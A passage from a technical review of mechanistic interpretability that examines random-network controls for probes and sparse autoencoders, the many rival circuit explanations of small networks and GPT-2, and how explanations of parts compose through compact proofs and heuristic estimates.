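$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks can be enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

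The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. One kind used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random versions of BERT. The later layers showed an upward trend, so a larger test might distinguish them from the random versions. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the random networks.

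Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether the trained layers add anything. The vectors for individual tokens already contain a lot of information about parts of speech, and much of it survives a pass through random layers. A trained network can therefore fail to beat a random one even when the information is present.

The third experiment randomised the layers of Pythia 160M but kept its trained token vectors. Probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. With the token vectors alone, they explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained ones, and by the final layer the difference between the two was far too large to be chance. The model does compute something about location, but comparing the probes with guessing would have attributed to its layers information that was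 already in the token vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to SAE features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. For some versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and either kept the trained token vectors or randomised those too. Another version was the model before training. As a stricter control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of token vectors, with fresh noise each time a token appeared. They then automatically labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels with Paulo and colleagues' marked-token test.

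For the largest model, the label scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as model size increased.

Most of those labels may well be true. A random network still gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "river" and correctly labelled "river". The control refutes the further claim that a high label score shows the SAE found something the model learned. However, when Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated a feature, they found that features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models but not of the randomised ones.

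Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and randomised part of the SAE. In one version they fixed the directions that the features add to the reconstruction at random values. In another they fixed the vectors that detect the features. In the most lenient version, the reconstruction directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random SAEs came close to ordinary ones:

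| Score | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The lenient version is only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. It is still surprising that the two kinds of SAE get similar editing scores, because the editing test changes the model's activations and measures the effect.

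The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and another type recovered three of the 3,200. So an SAE can reconstruct the data well whether it finds nearly all of the true features or nearly none.

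### Statistical tests of circuits

The p-value formula works for circuits if $T$ measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's outputs. Shi and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats their work as the closest existing version of what it recommends. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites the work of Shi and colleagues among the evidence that many published circuits fail when researchers require both that the circuit can do the task and that the model can't do it without the circuit.

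Any such test needs an alternative to compare the circuit with, and a weak alternative makes the test easy to pass. The alternative is usually a random group of components of the same size. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) illustrates how little this comparison can establish. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for reworded questions and ten new ones.

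When Yavuz gave these 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the gap barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model needs whatever the country. The comparison with random neurons refutes the idea that any 12 neurons would do, but only the swap between questions could have refuted the claim that these 12 carry information about Paris, and it counts heavily against that claim.

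### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Even when an explanation passes a fair test that its author fixed in advance, another explanation may pass it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. When the nodes outside the circuit are set to zero, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, and there is no sensible reason to prefer one over the other because both nodes play the same role in the network. Further interventions can distinguish the three circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1 but the circuit $\{B\}$ predicts 0, which rules it out. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out $\{A\}$, leaving only $\{A, B\}$.

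Méloux and colleagues measured how common this problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

In the circuit-first approach, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose value follows from the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

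A simpler network shows how one circuit can have several readings. Let $h_1 = a + b$, let $h_2$ be 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and let the output be $h_1 - 2h_2$:

| $a, b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If values of 1 and above count as true, $h_1$ is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts as true, it is an AND gate. The AND reading fails because $h_2$ is also an AND gate, and two AND gates can't distinguish the first row from the second. If we add a neuron $h_3$ that copies $h_1$ and let the output use the average of the two, at least one of $h_1$ and $h_3$ has to be an OR gate, but the other can be either, so the circuit has three valid readings. Adding more redundant neurons increases the number of valid readings.

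*Algorithm first.* The researchers listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", and tested two by hand. They found 159 mappings from these two formulas onto groups of neurons that had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% and were minimal by the paper's definition. Both formulas had such mappings.

The totals overstate the number of interesting rivals. The search counts every subgraph, so adding a connection that does nothing to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But the totals also omit some explanations, because the circuit-first search never spread a gate over several neurons and the researchers tested only two of the 56 formulas.

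When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These are underestimates because the researchers tried only the sparser circuits in the larger networks. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

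When the researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per task fell as they went from one gate to four, and changed little from four to six. This is likely because a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity. The result is mildly encouraging for language models, which do a huge number of tasks, but they are also vastly larger, so they may still have capacity to spare.

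Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last part, with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the earlier part can continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### Different circuits in language models

Two studies from 2026, both co-authored by Jingcheng Niu, looked for the same problem in language models and drew opposite conclusions. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that can do the indirect object task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the total, and both preferred the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of all the edges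 in either circuit and about what chance would produce. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmarks overlapped by 5% to 11%. Across 20 searches on the indirect object task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active during normal use. Some of their own results make me doubt this. When they removed the edges of the first circuit from the full model, its accuracy fell to 46%, which is no better than guessing. This left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, accuracy should have stayed much higher. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

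The circuits share only 11 edges, but those edges do the task with over 90% accuracy on their own, and three of them reach 86.7%. Without those three, the other circuits average 52.3%. Chen and colleagues reply that they can find accurate circuits without the three edges if they search separately for each order of the names. But then the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could succeed without working out which name occurs twice.

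The three-edge circuit probably gets the right answer in a way that the intact model doesn't. It runs from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. In the intact model, head 10.7, the former "negative name mover", pushes "Mary" down. The circuit cuts the inputs that determine where this head attends, so the head probably attends to all the tokens about equally. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead.

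Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and searched for circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models. The 75 resulting circuits differed between bands and were larger for rarer tokens. Anyone comparing only the circuits' edges might have concluded that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

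The researchers then tested each circuit on the other bands. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits helped on every band. In every model but the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Repeated searches within one band gave different circuits too, so much of the variation seems to come from the search algorithm, which has to choose between interchangeable edges.

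A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have found a real one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two behaviors used different components, and the same set of tests detected the difference. For the copying task, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of about one to three percentage points, depending on the model, so they could have missed a smaller one.

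The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with little overlap and compared them mainly by their edges and accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't penalise overlap, found a large common core, and checked whether activations were interchangeable. Their result is better evidence about mechanisms, but it concerns a simpler task. They also cite others' finding that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different internal computations, so a shared mechanism isn't guaranteed.

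Yavuz found that separate groups of neurons can each change a model's answer. In one example, a model answers "Scar" to a riddle that requires it to think first of Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the activations that 12 selected neurons have on the question about the main character makes it answer "Simba" instead. Across three models, this method worked for 28 of 32 riddles. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

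Those groups needn't be rival mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.8, any six neurons are enough to erase it, and the other six would work too. If the lead is 4.2, it takes nine, and any two groups of nine share at least six. This fits the finding that separate groups were much more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

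### Is there one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think all these explanations have a single target. They call it the ur-explanation, the ideal account of a model's behaviour on a set of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if the intermediate values it gives match the model's activations at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the outputs to match. If the three-edge circuit works as suggested, it is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

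They defend the ur-explanation by applying the no-miracles argument twice:

1. Networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't correspond to anything in the world, so there is something in the network to discover.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what it says they do. This too would be a miracle unless the explanation roughly matched the ur-explanation.

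The argument gives us reason to believe that a successful explanation is roughly right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but I don't think this follows. In the XOR network, tens of thousands of readings succeed, and redundancy explains their success without any miracle.

They could answer that logic gates are too crude and that a faithful explanation must match the activations themselves. But the stricter the match, the closer the explanation comes to a complete record of the network's calculations. Such a record, which they discuss in an appendix, always exists and is always correct, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. An explanation has to leave things out to be useful, and there can be several ways to do that. They accept that the best choice depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. So someone could believe in a single ur-explanation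 and still expect researchers to arrive at several good descriptions of it.

Pluralists see nothing wrong with having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities and make identical predictions. Pragmatists go further and say that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Wu and colleagues defended subspace patching partly on these grounds.

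Rival explanations can still cause problems under the pragmatic view, despite its appeal. In the network with two copies of the input, someone who relied on $\{A\}$ to switch the behaviour off would remove $A$ and find that the behaviour continued.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position that allows for this. Researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure errors. Once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact which explanations do best. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them as a group. The paper also points out that a realist needs this analysis just as much, because evidence that fits several algorithms can't show which is the true one.

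### Conflicts and levels

Méloux and colleagues say that two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is too broad for some purposes. For example, in the network with two copies, $A$ is enough to produce the output, and so is $B$. These two explanations conflict only if each author adds that the other node is irrelevant.

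A more practical test is to look for an intervention whose result the two explanations predict differently. If one exists, the explanations conflict, and running the intervention will refute at least one of them. If none exists, choosing between them doesn't change what to expect from the network.

Many explanations that seem to compete describe the same system at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's scheme, which separates what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or numerical details. For the first small XOR network, "it checks whether the inputs differ", "it computes OR and AND and combines them" and "it outputs $h_1 - 2h_2$" are all correct. The claim that its hidden units compute "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$" does compete with the OR-and-AND account, since both describe the algorithm. That claim is false, because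 the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations.

The same distinction explains part of the disagreement about language models. Two circuits with different edges conflict over which connections matter if each is presented as complete, but both can still carry out the algorithm "find the earlier occurrence and copy the next token".

It is harder to say whether two readings of the same neuron conflict. In the XOR network with the extra neuron, $h_3$ stores the sum of the inputs. A value of 1 means that at least one input is 1 but not both, so the OR and AND readings are both true descriptions of what it stores. They conflict as claims about what the network uses. On the OR reading, changing $h_3$ from 1 to 2 should make no difference, because both values count as true, but on the inputs (0, 1) it changes the output from 1 to 1.5. On the AND reading, changing $h_3$ from 0 to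 1 should make no difference, but on the inputs (0, 0) it changes the output from 0 to 0.5. Both readings passed the test on ordinary inputs but fail this one, because the network uses the sum.

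## When explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole

Even a complete account of one neuron leaves almost all of a language model unexplained. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and current models are far larger. Researchers therefore explain a few parts at a time and hope that enough of these explanations will add up to an explanation of the model.

Suppose a component $f$ feeds a component $g$, and we have an explanation of each with a known error. The two explanations compose if some rule, using only the explanations and their errors, produces an explanation of the pair and bounds its error. If researchers have to test the pair from scratch, explaining the parts hasn't saved them much work.

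### Which explanation objects compose

Labels and context sets don't compose into an explanation of the whole, because they leave out how one unit affects another. If a neuron labelled "days of the week" sends a value of 2.7 to a neuron labelled "appointments", you can't work out from the labels how the second neuron will respond.

We can combine directions into an explanation of the whole network only if we know what each layer does to them. This is easy if the layer multiplies by a matrix $W$, because a direction $d$ becomes $Wd$ and a sum of directions becomes the sum of the results. MLP neurons make it harder. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. The neuron outputs 1 when both features have strength 1, but 0 when only one is present at that strength, so someone who studied them separately would conclude that neither affects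 the neuron.

Circuits are easy to join as graphs, but joining two faithful circuits can produce an unfaithful one. Suppose $p$ and $q$ both copy an input that is 0 or 1, $r$ copies $p$, $s$ copies $q$, and the network outputs 1 if $r$ or $s$ is 1. One researcher sets $q$ to zero, leaves the second layer intact, and finds that $\{p\}$ is a perfect circuit for the first layer. Another sets $r$ to zero, leaves the first layer intact, and finds that $\{s\}$ is a perfect circuit for the second. Their union $\{p, s\}$ always outputs 0, because $q$ and $r$ are now both set to zero and $s$ copies $q$. The researchers could have avoided this by requiring the first circuit to reproduce everything the second layer receives, not just the final output.

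Causal abstractions do have a composition rule. Let $\tau_0$, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ translate the activations before $f$, between $f$ and $g$, and after $g$ into values of the algorithm's variables. Let $f^*$ and $g^*$ be the algorithm's steps. If $\tau_1(f(x)) = f^*(\tau_0(x))$ and $\tau_2(g(z)) = g^*(\tau_1(z))$, then

$$\tau_2(g(f(x))) = g^*(\tau_1(f(x))) = g^*(f^*(\tau_0(x)))$$

Explanations of $f$ and $g$ combine into an explanation of the whole only if both use the same $\tau_1$. If one researcher counts activations above 0 as true and another counts only those above 0.5, they disagree about an activation of 0.3. The explanation of $g$ also has to hold for every activation that $f$ can output.

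Ladner and Althoff want to verify entire language models this way. They would draw a box around the activations that enter each block of the model, prove a limit on the sparse autoencoder's error anywhere in that box, and check that everything a block can output lies inside the next block's box. They have proved such limits for GPT-2 one layer at a time, and retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered its limit by about 90%. However, the boxes don't fit together yet, and the one at layer 6 is about five times too small.

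### How errors accumulate

Suppose an explanation has 50 steps and each is right on 98% of inputs. If the errors are independent, the share of inputs on which every step is right is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The true share of inputs on which the whole explanation is right could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. If all the steps fail on the same 2% of inputs, the whole explanation is right on the other 98%. If each step fails on a different 2%, the failures cover every input and the whole explanation is never right.

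When activations are continuous, the size of the errors matters too. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses a rule for this. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be a limit on the distance between the network's activations at layer $\ell$ and the explanation's version of them. If a layer can stretch distances by at most a factor $K$, and the explanation of that layer adds an error of at most $\delta$, then we can take

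$$\varepsilon_\ell = K\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta$$

With $K = 2$, $\delta = 0.1$ and an exact starting point, the limit on the error is 0.1 after one layer, $2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3$ after two, and $2 \times 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7$ after three. After twelve layers, the depth of GPT-2 small, it is 409.5. Halving $\delta$ would only halve this limit. If each layer halved distances, the error would stay below 0.2 at any depth.

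### Checking a step alone and in place

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed axioms that deal directly with accumulating errors. They treat the network as a chain of components and the explanation as a program with one step per component. A map $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after component $i$ into the program's values, as in causal abstraction. A second map, $\gamma_i$, translates values back into activations, so one can run a step of the program inside the network.

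The four main axioms combine two choices:

| | The step starts from the network's translated activations | The step starts from the program's own earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the values after the step | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Put the result back into the network and compare the final answers | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each axiom requires agreement on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. If $a_i$ stands for the network's activations after component $i$, $h_i$ for the program's step and $v_i$ for the program's value when it runs from the beginning, the two equivalence axioms require

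$$\alpha_i(a_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1})) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha_i(a_i) = h_i(v_{i-1}) = v_i$$

A component check tests each step as if the earlier steps had been right, whereas a prefix check lets earlier mistakes carry over. Palumbo and colleagues prove that if every component check has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the prefix error after $i$ steps is at most $i\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, this bound reaches 100% at 50 steps and no longer guarantees anything. For replaceability, they could derive a similar guarantee only under strong assumptions, such as every component of the network being invertible.

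The main test case is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)", and the model has to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies it. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76% of them correctly. According to the explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. Then 34 neurons in the second layer evaluate the formula under various assignments (there are 32 possible), and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

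| Error rate | Parse the clauses | Evaluate assignments | Combine the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.28% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.28% | 1.28% |

These figures are the upper ends of confidence intervals, and 0.004% means the test set had no mismatches. Even so, putting the parsed clauses back into the network changed 4.2% of its answers. The parsing is right, but translating clauses back into activations discards other information that the model sometimes uses.

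The 18.2% error rate overstates the problem because a formula counts as an error if even one of the 34 neurons doesn't match. If the neurons' errors were independent, each neuron would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Most of these errors don't affect the answer, since one active neuron can be enough for "satisfiable".

A more accurate explanation of a model's parts can give a less accurate explanation of the whole. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler account of the neurons, in which each neuron responds to a formula when at least one of a few assignments satisfies it. This account was wrong about the neurons more often than their other account (30.9% of the time), but its final answers differed from the model's less often (0.29%, against 1.28%).

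The translation back into activations, $\gamma$, also helps the explanation reproduce the model's answers. Any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", but $\gamma$ turns "true" into an activation of 2. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons changed about 25% of the model's answers. The model probably adds up moderate activations from several neurons, and the explanation simplifies this sum to a logical "or".

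An experiment on what the component checks miss replaced each parsed clause with a random one 1% of the time, so almost 10% of formulas contained a mistake. The component checks on the two later steps gave the same results as before, but the error measured by the prefix check on the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%. Adding up the component errors gives a worst-case error of 28%, which would have made the explanation look far less reliable than it was.

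The axioms are harder to apply to networks with parallel branches. A redundant branch can hide a faulty step, much as GPT-2 small's backup heads hide the loss of the name movers, so researchers would have to replace several parts at once to find it. Palumbo and colleagues have only a preliminary axiom for this, and checking it would take too much computation. They also sketch how to check the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small but don't do it. The published explanation of that circuit doesn't specify how the model combines the outputs of heads that do the same job, or exactly what information the S-inhibition heads pass on, so anyone turning it into a program would have to make up those steps.

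### Compact proofs

Another approach turns the explanation into a proof about the whole network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves statements of the form "this model's accuracy is at least $b$". Each proof consists of a computation that takes the model's weights and returns $b$, and a mathematical argument that $b$ can never exceed the true accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound close to the exact accuracy with far less computation.

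"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
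| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of the attention head | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound related terms separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The simplified sequences contain at most three different numbers. If the model handles all the relevant simplified sequences correctly, its architecture guarantees that it handles the full sequence too. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by under five percentage points. The next proof treats all sufficiently small numbers together, because the head gives them little attention. It reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but guarantees a much lower accuracy.

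The last two rows differ in how they combine bounds on different parts of the model. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to the right answer's lead and another contributes $10 - y$, with $y$ between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but if we bound each part separately, both minimums are 0 and we can prove only that the lead is at least 0. This is because we have allowed $y$ to be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable into one of the terms before bounding them. This doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

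An explanation of a model that is right 99.9% of the time may be correct even if it only leads to a proof of 70% accuracy. The proof has to assume that everything unexplained takes the most harmful values possible, and these assumptions compound. For example, the table of attention scores between numbers is a product of several matrices. It follows one simple pattern almost perfectly, with a strength of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest pattern. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors combine, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established nothing useful. They regard such patternless error as a major obstacle and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why it stays small.

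Ayonrinde and Jaburi see compact proofs as a way to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation, with the tightness of the bound measuring accuracy and the length of the proof measuring simplicity. The grade also depends on the proof writer's skill, as the doubling from 34.9% to 70.2% shows.

### Interactions between learned features

Gross and colleagues wrote their proof strategies by hand for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to get a proof from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. Every layer shares the same list of feature strengths, so the features are the same in neighbouring layers.

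The proof uses the rule $K\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between what a layer computes from the reconstructed activations and what the crosscoder reconstructs after that layer. Part of this difference comes from features acting together, as in the neuron that needed both $a$ and $b$. In the MLPs, the researchers keep the strongest feature at each neuron on each input and count the influence of the others as error. An attribution graph can assign such errors to error nodes for one prompt, but a proof has to bound them on every input it covers.

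In ordinary crosscoders for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total influence on a neuron. Penalising the influence of the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In one layer of a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance with all features, compared with 10% in a crosscoder trained without the penalty.

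A stronger penalty raised the strongest feature's share to 80% and increased reconstruction error by only 20%. But in the same layer, the crosscoder preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as before, even when it used all its features. The penalty made the features easier to combine partly by making them a less faithful description of the model.

The researchers obtained useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model, because the accumulated errors are still too large. They also haven't fully treated attention or the rescaling step between layers.

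### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been trying to make such estimates rigorous. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a default rule. If nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, estimate the average of their product as

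$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

For the explanation with 50 steps, a proof that uses only the individual error rates can't rule out failure on every input, whereas this rule estimates that the explanation succeeds on 36% of inputs. If someone points out that the steps all fail on the same inputs, the estimate should rise to 98%. A heuristic argument always gives a best guess, but a later argument can overturn it.

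The main example comes from number theory. About one in $\ln N$ of the numbers up to $N$ is prime, so if "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, both would hold for about $N/(\ln N)^2$ values of $x$ up to $N$. Accounting for known connections between the two events raises this estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence gives the same first estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, but one of those is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Independence is a reasonable default assumption until someone notices a connection like this.

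Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns an estimate of the quantity. The estimates should add up consistently and respect proofs, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change them. They knew of no program that met all these requirements, and they accepted that even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

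ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the group turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs better than random sampling does. *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, which is that a method that exploits the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. It suggests that this conjecture could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, in which the quality of an explanation depends on the estimates it makes possible.

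The method works for some simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They start with a statistical description of the inputs, including averages and correlations, and use the weights to work out how each layer changes it. This is full composition, because each step uses only the previous layer's description and the next layer's weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

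The result is a long list of statistics, which is harder to read than "this head copies the name". The main results are also for networks with random weights, and the researchers expect the error to grow with depth. Activations in a trained network can be related in many more ways, and an estimate that misses an important relation could be as wrong as the one for $x$ and $x+1$.

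## Comparing explanations that come from different methods

A list of statistics about a layer and the label "this head copies the name" can both explain part of a network, but they have so little in common that it is hard to relate them. Someone comparing two explanations may be asking any of three separate questions: whether they are the same, whether they contradict each other, or which is better. For example, descriptions of a network at different levels can differ without contradicting each other, and two explanations that do contradict each other may both be wrong.

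Contradiction is the easiest to test, by running an intervention on which the explanations disagree. The other two questions require a common scale.

### A label against a circuit

Suppose a label predicts a neuron's activations with a correlation of 0.8, and a circuit recovers 87% of the logit gap between "Mary" and "John". These scores can't be compared directly. The correlation measures how well someone with the label can guess one neuron's activations, while the percentage measures how much of one behaviour remains when the heads outside the circuit output their average values. The label could predict the activations perfectly even if the neuron had nothing to do with choosing names.

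A head's label and a circuit can be compared only when both predict the same quantity, such as the change in the logit gap when we remove GPT-2 small's three name movers. If we only had the label "copies the name of the person who receives the object" for each of these heads, we would expect most of the gap to disappear. The full circuit includes the backup heads, so it predicts the much smaller drop that actually occurs. This test favors the circuit, because Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by running this same experiment. If we ask instead which texts outside the task make a name mover attend to a name, only the label suggests an answer.

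The labels may still be right, because they predicted a large loss only on the assumption that no other heads do the same job.

### Equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "first compute $a + b$" and "first compute $b + c$" are not equivalent, because the network with hidden units $a + b$ and $c$ implements only the first.

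Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so they estimate equivalence from a sample. Their procedure compares two models without requiring an interpretation of either:

1. Find components that don't affect how each model does the task, and alter them to make two variants of each model. The variants should share the original's interpretation.
2. Take one variant of the first model. Measure how well linear maps can convert its activations into those of its sibling and back, then do the same with a variant of the second model.
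3. Score 1 if the sibling is at least as close as the variant of the other model, and 0 otherwise.
4. Swap the roles of the two models and score again.
5. Repeat all this $n$ times and add up the scores to get $s$. The models' congruity is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models share an interpretation, the sibling should be closer in only about half of the $2n$ comparisons, so $s \approx n$ and the congruity is close to 1. If the sibling is always closer, $s = 2n$ and the congruity is 0. If $n = 10$ and the sibling is closer in 13 of the 20 comparisons, the congruity is 0.7.

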